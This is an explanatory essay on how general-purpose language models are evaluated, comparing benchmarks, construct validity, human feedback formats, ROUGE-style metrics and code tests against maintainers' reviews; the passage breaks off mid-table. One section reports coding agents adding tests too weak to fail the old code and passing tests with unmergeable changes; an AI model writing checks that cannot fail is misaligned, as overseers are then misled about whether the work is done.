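# Human Feedback as a Measure of General-Purpose Language Models

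## Benchmarks, general-purpose models and human feedback

A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on large amounts of it. A general-purpose language model is built to handle any request in ordinary language, from a question about tax to the draft of a wedding speech. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The companies that build them, and the people who choose between them, need to know how good a model is and whether a new version improves on the last. Most of their evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed tests with a set scoring rule, and from human feedback, which is people's judgements of a model's writing. Developers also train models on those judgements, so human feedback affects both a model's behaviour and its ranking.

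### What a benchmark is

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, describe a benchmark as a dataset combined with a metric, which a community of researchers has picked up as a shared way to compare methods. The dataset holds the test items. The metric is the rule that turns a model's answers into a score. An item can be as plain as this invented one:

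> Which organ produces insulin? (A) the liver (B) the pancreas (C) the kidney (D) the spleen

For each multiple-choice question, the dataset stores the letter of the correct answer, such as B. A scoring program gives the model 1 if its letter matches the stored one and 0 otherwise, and the average over all the questions is the model's accuracy. MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks for language models, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions at college level. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, recounts that technology executives have recited their companies' MMLU scores to shareholders.

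Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat a benchmark score as an estimate of how the model would do on further items from the same source. The estimate is sound if the model has not trained on the test items, if the items are independent draws from one population, and if there are enough of them. A score of 80% on 100 independent items has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, while on 14,042 items the margin is under one point. But even a very precise score measures performance only on that kind of item, and any claim about a different task needs further assumptions and evidence for them. Their example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits on which current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy. That figure is very useful for judging whether a machine can read handwritten digits, but much less useful for judging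 whether it can read a handwritten letter.

### The Common Task Framework

The word "benchmark" came to AI from computer purchasing, where buyers ran the same program on several machines to decide which one to buy. AI researchers took up the practice on a large scale in the 1980s. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, had been one of the field's main funders during years when researchers failed to keep their promises about translation and object recognition. Its staff needed a way to tell whether anybody was making progress, and they settled on what is now called the Common Task Framework. Raji and colleagues credit Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA as its main promoters and list three elements: public training data labeled with the right answers, competitors who all attempt the same task, and a referee who scores their submissions.

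DARPA's speech recognition test of March 1987 is an early example of a benchmark. Pallett (1987), at the National Bureau of Standards, wrote its rules in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*. Texas Instruments had recorded people reading sentences from a restricted subject area. Teams at Carnegie Mellon University and the company BBN received some of these recordings to develop their systems. In the last week of February, they received a separate set for the test. Each test used 100 sentences. For systems meant to work with any speaker, ten people supplied ten sentences each.

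A sentence counted as correct only if the system got every word right without adding or dropping any. The teams also had to report the percentage of individual words recognised. They could not tune a system on the test material or leave out sentences it had failed to parse. Pallett even specified that HONG-KONG counted as one word and BERING STRAIT as two. Scoring was still loosely supervised, since each team could use its own scoring software and send its results to the Bureau afterwards. The systems were also slow, getting through three to five sentences in half an hour in a companion test with live speakers.

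The format suited speech recognition because the test was a small piece of the job. Each word in a transcript is either right or wrong, and the test sentences came from the same subject area as the sentences the systems were meant to handle, so a team with a rising score had very probably built a better recogniser. The format suited translation less well because a sentence has several good translations, but translating text from one language into another was still a single job. Researchers needed to check whether the test sentences resembled the ones people wanted to translate. Shared scoring also sped up the work. Researchers who had been comparing results twice a year could now evaluate an experiment every hour and see small gains add up even when breakthroughs were rare.

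### Models that take any request

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI by its ability to perform a variety of tasks rather than one specialised function. The same language model can summarise a contract and explain a rash, so the items in a test are no longer a sample of a single job.

Researchers responded by bundling tests. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) and its successor SuperGLUE each combined several language tasks, and their creators presented them as a general-purpose evaluation of language understanding. Raji and colleagues object that the bundles held whatever tasks were easily available, with no theory of what general ability consists of. They are questioning construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what people say it measures. Bundling also makes rankings less stable. The Max Planck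 Institute for Intelligent Systems essay compares a multi-task benchmark to an election in which every task casts a vote, and adding weak models can change the order of the top models.

The machine learning researcher Ben Recht follows the same shift through OpenAI's models in *Benchmarking Culture* (2026). OpenAI made its case for GPT-2 with fairly standard datasets and metrics. For GPT-3 it used evaluations that were harder to define, though still with tables of scores, and for GPT-4 it advertised results on standardised tests. Recht thinks customers, not leaderboards, will settle the value of such products by how they spend their money.

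Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risks in the real world. For usefulness, the gap is the difference between what benchmark scores show about a model and how well it serves its users. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) identifies such a gap in 28 documented deployments across education, healthcare, software engineering and law. In one, code-writing systems that scored high on tests of whether code works put security vulnerabilities into nearly 40% of their solutions. The cases show that the gap occurs but are weak evidence of how often, because they are all documented failures and several of the systems, including a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, were not language models.

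The gap matters because people outside research act on the scores. According to *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025), static benchmarks still inform model release decisions, marketing, procurement guidelines and public policy debates.

### Forms of human feedback

The survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023) defines human feedback as a function. It takes a request *x* and one or more outputs *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ, and it returns some feedback *f*:

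*h*(*x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ) = *f*

Forms of feedback differ mainly in whether *f* is a number, an order of preference, a list of faults or a comment. The function doesn't use a stored correct answer, as a multiple-choice benchmark must, so the person supplies both the standard and the judgment.

Four forms of human feedback matter most, and one invented example illustrates them. Two models answer the same request from a user: "Write a two-sentence note to my neighbour. A parcel came for her on Tuesday and it's with me at number 12."

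**Answer A:** "Hello, a parcel came for you on Tuesday and I have it here at number 12. Knock any evening to pick it up."

**Answer B:** "Dear neighbour, I am pleased to inform you that a parcel addressed to you arrived on Thursday. It is safe with me at number 12. Please collect it at your earliest convenience."

| Form of feedback | What the person does | Possible result here |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute rating | Scores each answer on a scale | A gets 4 out of 5, B gets 2 |
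| Pairwise preference | Says which of the two answers is better | A is better than B |
| Error marking | Points out specific faults | B has the wrong day and one sentence too many |
| Reaction in a product | Uses the answer, or doesn't | A user who received A copies it; a user who received B clicks thumbs-down |

An absolute rating gives some idea of how far apart two answers are, but it is hard to sum up a piece of writing in one number, and raters may give the same number to answers of similar quality. A pairwise preference tends to be easier to collect, but it doesn't record how much better the preferred answer was. Researchers also combine the two. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, showed people two outputs side by side and had them score each from 1 to 5, because earlier work had found that raters agree most when they see several outputs together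 and rate each one.

Error marking takes more effort and gives more detail. Hosking and colleagues asked people whether a response had each of ten possible faults, including factual error, repetition, irrelevance and refusal of a reasonable request. On their list, "Thursday" counts as an inconsistency because it changes information from the request, and the third sentence counts as a formatting error. Professional translators who use the Multidimensional Quality Metrics scheme mark the exact words at fault and record the type and severity of each error. People can also write a comment or correct the text themselves. According to *Bridging the Gap*, simpler formats are generally easier to collect and to use in training but contain less information.

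Unlike the other forms of feedback, reactions in a product don't require anyone to set up a study. Some are deliberate, such as a thumbs-down, and others are by-products of use, such as copying the text or asking for another version. The user normally sees one answer rather than two, and the company has to work out what the behaviour meant. For example, a user who closes the window may have got what they needed or given up.

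Feedback can also come from either annotators or users. Researchers and companies recruit annotators to judge outputs, usually for requests that somebody else wrote. Annotators range from crowdworkers on a single short job to specialists who work with a developer for months. Users judge answers to their own requests. In the parcel example, an annotator can catch the wrong day by comparing B with the request, but only the user knows whether the neighbour is a friend who would find B absurdly stiff, or whether they would want to offer "any evening". Some systems collect comparisons directly from users. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the best known, Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), as a service where people ask chatbots their own questions and vote on the responses head to head.

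### The case for human feedback

Hosking and colleagues, who go on to criticise the practice, explain briefly how it became standard. A language model's flexibility is its great advantage, and that same flexibility makes an all-purpose metric hard to design. By 2023 researchers who evaluated open-ended writing had therefore settled on asking people for one overall score. Laid out in full, the case for relying on human feedback has five premises:

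1. Benchmarks sample few of the tasks that people bring to a general-purpose model.
2. Many of the outputs that people ask for have no single right answer.
3. A person can compare two outputs for the same request, whatever the task.
4. These comparisons track the quality of the outputs well enough to serve as a measure.
5. The same comparisons can train the model to produce better outputs.

One can accept some of these claims and reject others. Mondal and Bhardwaj agree that benchmark scores miss much of what people need from a model, but they also consider preference win rates, the share of comparisons that a model wins, a doubtful stand-in for usefulness. They would rather measure whether people become better at reaching their own goals over time. Even if a person can say which of two notes to a neighbour is better, it doesn't follow that the choice is a good guide to quality, since almost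 anyone can state a preference about almost anything. The claim about training goes further. Developers usually act on it through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce outputs that people are likely to rate highly. People's judgements then help shape the outputs they judge later.

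## The tasks that benchmarks leave out

The case for human feedback starts from the premise that benchmarks cover few of the tasks people use general-purpose models for. How much this matters depends on what a score is meant to measure. Researchers often treat it as evidence of a broad ability, such as reasoning or language understanding, while someone choosing a model for an office wants to know how well it will handle that office's requests. A benchmark can be good evidence of one and poor evidence of the other.

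### Construct validity

Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for things nobody can observe directly, such as personality traits. The construct is what the tester wants to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) use the example of GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of school maths problems. Its construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, its task is answering word problems, and its metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the stored one. They consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of school maths, but are less comfortable when people treat the result as a measure of logical reasoning as a whole.

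Evidence of construct validity takes several forms. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, separates content validity, which is whether the tasks cover the relevant domain, from evidence about how scores relate to other tests or to behaviour after release. The claim that benchmarks leave out tasks concerns content validity, which making a test more repeatable does not improve. A driving test made up only of questions about road signs could give each candidate the same mark every time without measuring whether they can steer.

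### The argument from GLUE

Raji and colleagues took the title of their paper from a Sesame Street storybook in which Grover visits a museum that is supposed to hold everything in the whole wide world. A door in the museum marked "Everything Else" leads back outside. They think a benchmark can no more cover general ability than a museum can hold everything, because general ability has no boundary and any dataset is a finite collection that particular people put together from the material they had. The included tasks could still stand for the missing ones if a theory of general ability explained why they were the right tasks to include. Raji and colleagues found no such theory, and without one a high score shows only that a model can do the included tasks and carry over what it has learned from one to another.

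GLUE is one of Raji and colleagues' two main cases. (The other is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs.) GLUE's creators informally asked colleagues to suggest tasks and received 30 suggestions, but dropped many for practical reasons, such as licensing problems, complicated formats or too little room for models to improve. The final set had two tasks about single sentences, two about similarity and paraphrase, and four about inference, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In every task, the model had to classify a sentence or a pair of sentences, and it never had to write anything. All the text was in English. Raji and colleagues also point out that GLUE did not systematically cover negation or the ways in which context changes what a sentence means.

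SuperGLUE added question answering and a task that involves identifying who or what a pronoun refers to. This widened the range somewhat, but the benchmark was still a short list of exercises with fixed answers. In January 2021, Microsoft nevertheless described its model's better-than-human score on SuperGLUE as "an important milestone toward general AI".

A finite dataset can still represent something much larger. A poll of a thousand voters can represent millions because the pollster knows who the voters are and can draw from them at random. GLUE could not be sampled this way because there was no list of everything that language understanding involves. The argument is therefore very strong against claims about general ability, but weaker against claims about usefulness, because the requests that people send to a model do form a population, and the companies that run the models have records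 of them. Raji and colleagues allow for this, since they recommend benchmarks for concrete tasks in a stated context. For broader questions about a model, they suggest other methods, such as audits and error analysis.

### Benchmarks after GLUE

Many benchmarks newer than GLUE have similar weaknesses. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable language model benchmark. Most of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Of the benchmarks, 12.3% used only datasets that were easy to get hold of, and another 27.0% relied on them in part. Only 17.1% used any random sampling from a defined set of possible tasks.

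Convenient material can leave gaps that aren't obvious from a benchmark's name. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a maths exam that uses numbers that are easy to handle on paper because students take it without a calculator. A benchmark built from its questions wouldn't predict how well a model handles awkward numbers. They also found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a question in plain English. About half of the papers (53.4%) gave some evidence that their benchmark was valid.

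These percentages are rough. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement was only moderate, and the review left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. Still, the practice of building tests from whatever is available clearly continued after GLUE.

*BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for about 70,000 test items from more than 20 benchmark collections. A person describes a use for a model, the tool returns the closest items, and a language model grades whether they are relevant. For broad topics such as law or marketing, 89% of the top 20 results were at least partly relevant, compared with 56% for specific requests based on real use of AI systems, such as tips for winter gardening. Some of that drop may occur because specific requests are harder for the tool to match, but Diddee and colleagues also suspect a shortage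 of suitable items.

The gaps also appear within a single skill. In a search for items about writing a function in Python, 87% of the results were fully relevant, compared with 29% for the programming language Java and 10% for the language Go. A company that writes its software in Go therefore learns less from a model's coding score than it might expect from the label. Creative writing was more even, with 76% for fantasy stories and 52% for historical fiction.

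### What people ask models to do

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave an early account of how OpenAI's customers used a general-purpose model. The paper introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on people's judgements of its answers. Contractors sorted customers' requests by type. Open-ended generation made up 45.6% and brainstorming 11.2%, or about 57% together. The paper's examples of these include requests for a short story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach and for five ways to regain enthusiasm for a career. Question answering and classification, the main tasks in benchmarks like GLUE, accounted for only about 18%. The remaining quarter was chat, rewriting, summarisation and a few smaller categories.

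Ouyang and colleagues then tested whether public datasets could prepare a model for this mix. FLAN and T0 are two collections of such datasets, with written instructions added to each task. OpenAI trained one copy of GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about as many from T0. Contractors compared both models' answers to customers' requests with InstructGPT's. They preferred InstructGPT in 78% of comparisons with the FLAN model and 79% with the T0 model.

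Ouyang and colleagues give two explanations. Researchers design public datasets around tasks that a program can score easily, such as classification and question answering, but customers mostly wanted other kinds of tasks. Dataset makers also have difficulty collecting a wide enough variety of inputs, especially the kind that real users would send.

The comparison favoured InstructGPT in some ways, because it had learned from requests that other customers had sent to the same service and had an extra stage of training on human preferences. But Ouyang and colleagues also tested an earlier version, which had only learned to imitate contractors' answers to about 13,000 requests. The FLAN model won 29.8% of comparisons with this simpler version, and the T0 model won 26.8%, so the extra stage of training can't account for the whole gap. Training on a small set of examples that resembled customers'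 requests produced answers these judges liked more than training on a million examples from public datasets did, although it probably helped that the contractors who wrote the examples belonged to the same team as the judges.

FLAN and T0 served here as training data rather than as tests. The result is still relevant to benchmarks because both collections consist of the kinds of datasets researchers use as benchmarks. A model trained on them is roughly what a developer would get by aiming for high scores on such tasks.

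In 2022, the customers were mostly people trying out the models on OpenAI's test page, and nearly all of them wrote in English. Researchers now know far more about everyday use. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and mid-2025 and used language models to classify them so that no person read them. Nearly 80% of the messages fell under practical guidance, seeking information or writing. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts the shares at 29%, 24% and 24%.

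Seeking information is the closest of these to a benchmark question, because the answer should be the same for everyone. Chatterji and colleagues give the example of a runner who asks for the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon. A request from the same runner for a training plan counts as practical guidance, and a good plan depends on the runner's fitness and goals. Writing is hard to fit into a benchmark for a similar reason. About two-thirds of the writing messages asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise work on text that the user had supplied, so the quality of the answer depends on a document that no test designer has seen.

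According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the leading uses of ChatGPT in the second quarter of 2026. Requests that involve images and other media, which text-only benchmarks don't cover, had grown to 7.8% of messages. At work, people were more than twice as likely as elsewhere to have ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task.

All these figures describe personal accounts. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that they probably underrepresent business and technical use, because they exclude company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding product. The shortfall could be large. Chatterji and colleagues found that only 4.2% of the messages they studied concerned programming, but they cite a figure of 33% for work-related conversations with Claude. No single mix of tasks describes every user, so a software company would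 be unwise to choose a model based on what the average ChatGPT user wants.

### How the mix of tasks changes the winner

A small invented example shows what the mix can do to a ranking. Model A scores 90 on questions with fixed answers and 50 on open-ended work. Model B scores 75 and 70. If *w* is the share of questions in the mix, a model's overall score is

overall score = *w* × (score on questions) + (1 − *w*) × (score on open-ended work)

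On a benchmark that contains only questions, *w* is 1, so A scores 90 and B scores 75. In the InstructGPT figures, questions and classification made up 18% of requests and open-ended work made up 57%. If we set aside the remaining quarter, *w* is 0.24. A then scores 0.24 × 90 + 0.76 × 50 = 59.6, and B scores 0.24 × 75 + 0.76 × 70 = 71.2.

| Mix of tasks | Questions | Open-ended work | Model A | Model B |
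|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions-only benchmark | 100% | 0% | 90 | 75 |
| Company that mostly sorts complaints into categories | 80% | 20% | 82 | 74 |
| Break-even point | 57% | 43% | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| ChatGPT's three main uses, 2025 | 31% | 69% | 62.4 | 71.6 |
| InstructGPT customers, 2022 | 24% | 76% | 59.6 | 71.2 |

The ChatGPT row counts information-seeking as questions and the other two main uses as open-ended work, which is crude but good enough here. B wins whenever questions make up less than about 57% of the mix. The questions-only benchmark accurately measures how the models answer questions. It picks the right model for the company that sorts complaints but the wrong one for most of the users in the ChatGPT row.

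The example depends on A and B having different strengths. If one model were better at both kinds of work, it would win under any weights, and the missing tasks would affect only the size of its lead.

### Larger collections and merged scores

An obvious remedy is to test more tasks, as do BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, and HELM, a large benchmark study. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) counts 51 benchmarks and 142 models in HELM's data. Other researchers merge many scores into an index or a handful of ability estimates. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives a good reason for this. Any one maths benchmark may have wrong answers in its key, or questions that appeared in a model's training data, but these faults should partly average out across many separate maths benchmarks.

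Averaging scores across benchmarks works well for faults that differ from test to test, but it can't make up for a kind of work that nearly all the tests omit. Benchmarks have a lot in common. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 42.6% reused material from earlier benchmarks, and 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact match. Raji and colleagues had already argued in 2021 that adding more tests wouldn't solve the problem.

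Even a large collection of tasks covers some subjects thinly. BIG-bench includes a task called Hindu Knowledge, which Diddee and colleagues found to cover the hierarchy of deities but not the origins of the spiritual texts. They also compared eight models on this task and on the items about Hinduism in HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models complete passages. Some of the top models on Hindu Knowledge ranked near the bottom on the HellaSwag items. The comparison is small, but a buyer looking for a model that knew about Hinduism would have had little idea which ranking to trust.

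Merging scores can also produce a number that measures something other than what was intended. Kearns used results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public table of benchmark scores, to examine a standard statistical method for inferring a few hidden abilities from many scores. The main "ability" identified this way mostly tracked model size. Kearns developed an alternative that separates size from ability. It predicts scores on unseen benchmarks better than an existing method that condenses a model's known scores into a few numbers and predicts its other scores from those. Because this improvement is in predicting benchmark scores, it leaves open how well the estimates apply to tasks such as writing a training plan or redrafting a letter.

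The most serious reason to discount the missing tasks is that models good at one task tend to be good at others. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as closely as reasoning benchmarks agreed with one another. This makes it harder to treat reasoning and knowledge as separate abilities, and it supports using a short test. If one general ability explains most scores, the model that does best on the included tasks will probably do best on many of the missing ones.

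The same data give some reason to doubt that this extends to open-ended work. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, a shared answer format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject. For instance, a multiple-choice test of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests, not with the refusal tests that required written answers. The grading may explain part of this, since another language model marked most of the written answers and may have been biased. Desai and colleagues also left out any benchmark that needed human graders or more than one turn of conversation, so their study provides little evidence about the work that is hardest to score. Comparing benchmark scores directly with people's preferences is a better test of whether models that do well on benchmark questions also do well on open-ended work.

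Whoever builds a collection or an index still has to choose the tasks and their weights. A plain average gives every test the same weight, so the result depends on how many tests of each kind people have written. If nine tests out of ten consist of questions, model A from the example scores 86 and model B 74.5. A statistical index takes its weights from patterns among the included scores, so it also depends on which tests were included. Scores on different tests may also not be comparable. Raji and colleagues quote the machine learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, while someone about to eat a wild mushroom would want 99% or more.

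One reasonable way for an office to choose test tasks is to save a month of its requests, draw a random sample and test each model on that. It could give extra weight to requests where a mistake would be serious, since the most frequent requests aren't always the most important. The score would support a claim about that office's work and not about general ability, so the objection to GLUE would not apply. But for many offices, much of the sample would be requests for advice and drafting, which a program can't mark by checking answers against a stored key.

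## Outputs that have no single right answer

A program can score a draft or a summary without a multiple-choice answer key by measuring how closely it matches a reference, which is a good answer that someone wrote in advance. But another good answer can differ from the reference in nearly every word, so this method can rank models wrongly even when the benchmark contains exactly the right tasks.

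### Reference-based metrics

The best-known reference-based metrics are BLEU, which comes from machine translation, and ROUGE, which comes from summarisation. Both count shared words or short runs of words. BLEU is mainly a measure of how much of the output appears in the reference, and ROUGE of how much of the reference appears in the output. The simplest version of ROUGE uses single words:

ROUGE-1 recall = (words of the reference that also appear in the output) ÷ (words in the reference)

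A word that appears twice in the reference counts twice only if it also appears twice in the output. If the reference is "the cat sat on the mat", one model might write "the cat sat on the dog", which is false, and another might write "a feline rested on the rug", which is a fair paraphrase.

| Word in the reference | "the cat sat on the dog" | "a feline rested on the rug" |
|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | 1 |
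| cat | 1 | 0 |
| sat | 1 | 0 |
| on | 1 | 1 |
| the (second time) | 1 | 0 |
| mat | 0 | 0 |
| **ROUGE-1 recall** | **5/6** | **2/6** |

The false sentence scores much higher than the paraphrase. ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of neighbouring words, does slightly worse, giving the false sentence 4/5 and the paraphrase 1/5. Adding a second reference helps a little. If "a cat lay on the rug" also counts as a good answer, the paraphrase matches four of its six words, but the false sentence still scores 5/6 against the first reference.

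### Metrics compared with human ratings

In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017) tested 21 automatic metrics on 2,460 outputs from three natural language generation (NLG) systems, which turned structured data about restaurants and hotels into sentences. Three crowdworkers scored each sentence from 1 to 6 for informativeness, naturalness and overall quality, viewing two systems' sentences side by side.

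The researchers then calculated the correlation between each metric and the ratings, where 1 means that the metric ranks sentences exactly as people do and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. For informativeness, the best metric based on words or their meanings reached between 0.09 and 0.30, depending on the system and dataset. Random scores reached up to 0.09. The highest correlation in the study, 0.33, came from counting the words per sentence.

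One system produced "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello", where the reference was "the donatello has internet". People rated this sentence 6, but the word-overlap metrics averaged 1.4 on the same scale. Another system's sentence about a restaurant ended "called located at the riverside and at is". People rated it 1, and the word-overlap metrics averaged 2.4. Another metric, which compared the meaning of each sentence with the original data, scored the hotel sentence 5, much closer to the human rating, but it scored the garbled sentence 4.

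Some of the weakness comes from the ratings, since the crowdworkers agreed only moderately with one another. The word-based metrics had correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 with human ratings for sentences that people rated as uninformative, but 0.2 at most for average and good ones. Novikova and colleagues concluded that the metrics could help find a system's failures and were fairly reliable for comparing whole systems. The metrics were poor at distinguishing good sentences from acceptable ones, and most of the sentences were at least acceptable.

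*A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) reports that BLEU and similar metrics stayed just as popular after several studies had found that they correlated poorly with human judgement, because they were quick and cheap and paying people to rate outputs on a large scale was not feasible. The survey counts at least 36 new metrics between 2015 and 2020, some of which learn from human ratings, compared with about ten in use over the previous twelve years.

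### When the output is better than the reference

If reference-based metrics work best on bad outputs, they should become less useful as models improve. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found this at OpenAI in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Their models summarised Reddit posts, and the references were short summaries that the posters had written. One model learned to imitate those references through ordinary supervised training. Another had the same training and then learned from annotators' comparisons of summaries.

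Annotators chose between two summaries from the same model, and the researchers checked how often various rules would have picked the summary the annotator preferred. A coin toss would agree with an annotator 50% of the time.

| Rule for picking the better summary | Agreement on the supervised model's summaries | Agreement on the feedback-trained model's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Higher ROUGE score | 57% | 50% |
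| Longer summary | 57% | 56% |
| Reward model (a model that predicts annotators' choices) | 70% | 62% |
| Another annotator | 71% | 60% |

ROUGE did no better than picking the longer summary on the supervised model's outputs, and no better than chance on the feedback-trained model's. People also found the feedback-trained model's summaries harder to compare, as the last row shows, so ROUGE's accuracy fell partly because the summaries were closer in quality. But the reward model still agreed with annotators 62% of the time, so the summaries differed in quality in ways that ROUGE scores did not reflect.

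An exact copy of the reference gets a ROUGE recall of 1, and no output can score higher. This is reasonable while models write worse summaries than people do, because outputs closer to the reference are then usually better. But annotators preferred the larger feedback-trained model's summaries to the references about 65% of the time, even after an adjustment for length. A summary can then differ from the reference by being better or worse, and either difference lowers its score.

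Stiennon and colleagues give an example in which a 20-year-old asks for advice about a trip to the beach. He has had a girlfriend before, but this is his first actual date. The reference summary describes it as a first date after three years in a relationship, which is easy to misread. The supervised model's summary omits that it is his first date. The feedback-trained model's summary includes this and adds that the date is tomorrow and that he is nervous. By the count used for the cat sentences, the two models' summaries tie, each containing 11 of the reference's 21 words.

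References can also be poor from the start. CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of news articles for testing summarisers, uses the highlights from the news sites as references. Annotators gave these an average of 5.54 out of 7, while the first three sentences of each article, copied word for word, got 6.23. Length accounts for most of that gap. The researchers examined 20 cases in which annotators had strongly preferred the copied sentences. In 13 of them the highlights left out a key point, often because they were written for readers who had already seen the headline. In 10 the highlights contained information that wasn't in the article, so a model that learned to match these references would learn to make things up.

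Better references would fix the second problem but only postpone the first, since models may surpass those too. ROUGE still had some value here. Its scores matched people's judgment that the feedback-trained models adapted better to news articles than the supervised models that had also trained only on Reddit posts. This compared whole systems, the use for which Novikova and colleagues had found such metrics fairly reliable.

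### Code that passes its tests

Computer code only partly avoids this problem. Automated tests can run a program and check what it does, so the program doesn't have to resemble a reference, and two completely different programs can both pass. But tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, and the quality of code depends on more than its behaviour.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares automated tests with human review. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. The agent's code passed all of the human developers' tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and found that none was ready to merge into the project without further changes.

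Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, so the percentages for that group are very rough. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one didn't do the main job correctly despite passing. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair code that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers took for the whole task. Both projects have strict standards, and a small team with a script due on Friday might have accepted the code.

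METR (2026) ran a larger study with people who make these decisions. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed changes) that AI agents had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects with automated tests for each. The agents ran on five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each change. Except for a small sample of failed changes, the maintainers reviewed only changes that had passed the benchmark's tests.

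METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so their decisions are far from a perfect standard. To allow for this, METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, scores based on the maintainers' decisions were still about 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark scores. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Many of the rejections were for poor code quality, such as ignoring a project's conventions, which the tests were not meant to measure. Others were for breaking other code or failing to fix the reported problem, which better tests could have caught.

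The comparison disadvantaged the agents because they had a single attempt, while a human developer normally revises a change after comments. But it also favored them, because the maintainers ignored the usual requirement to include new tests. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the problems.

Tests can also reject correct solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified, chosen from problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had such tests. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. It had found an exception in only one of the 27 problems it checked, but if OpenAI's audit is right, the real gap may be somewhat smaller than METR's 24 points.

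OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the best models' pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Decoder reported that OpenAI then reviewed that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation because roughly 30% of the tasks were too strict, vague or misleading.

Newer agents write better code than the ones METR studied. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, Miguel de Icaza (2026) estimates that AI plays some part in about 80% of the changes people propose to his project. He writes that AI fixes went from wrong or superficial to roughly right over the past year. This is only one project, but maintainers would probably accept more changes from a current model than from those in METR's sample.

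Passing tests is different from being accepted. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines changes that coding agents proposed to make software faster. Projects accepted 55% of the proposals that included changes to tests and 58% of those that didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the added tests were useless. One allowed 100 milliseconds for handling 100 file paths, but the old code took about 41 microseconds per call, so it would have passed too.

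### Checkable and open-ended tasks

When an answer can be checked, checking it is still better than asking which answer people prefer. If a user asks for 17% of £2,340, one answer might explain each step in a friendly way and arrive at £379.80, while another just gives £397.80. Many people would choose the first if they didn't do the sum themselves, but a calculator shows that the second is right. Likewise, if a mathematician writes a proof in a formal language, a program can verify every step, whether or not readers find the argument convincing. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement is the one the mathematician meant to prove.

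A complete test suite would likewise settle whether code works. Test suites are rarely complete, but researchers can improve them. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) identifies 484 incorrect code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks for training agents. The researchers turned examples of the errors into 493 new tests, which caught 264 of the 484. For many of the others, they had no correct agent-written solution to confirm that a new test was fair. A test that only the original developer's code can pass may just be checking for that developer's approach.

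Most requests have answers that are harder to check than a sum but easier to check than a matter of taste. The five requests below are ordered by how much of the answer can be checked.

| Task | What a check can settle | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Work out 17% of £2,340 | Whether the answer is right | Almost nothing, unless the user wanted an explanation |
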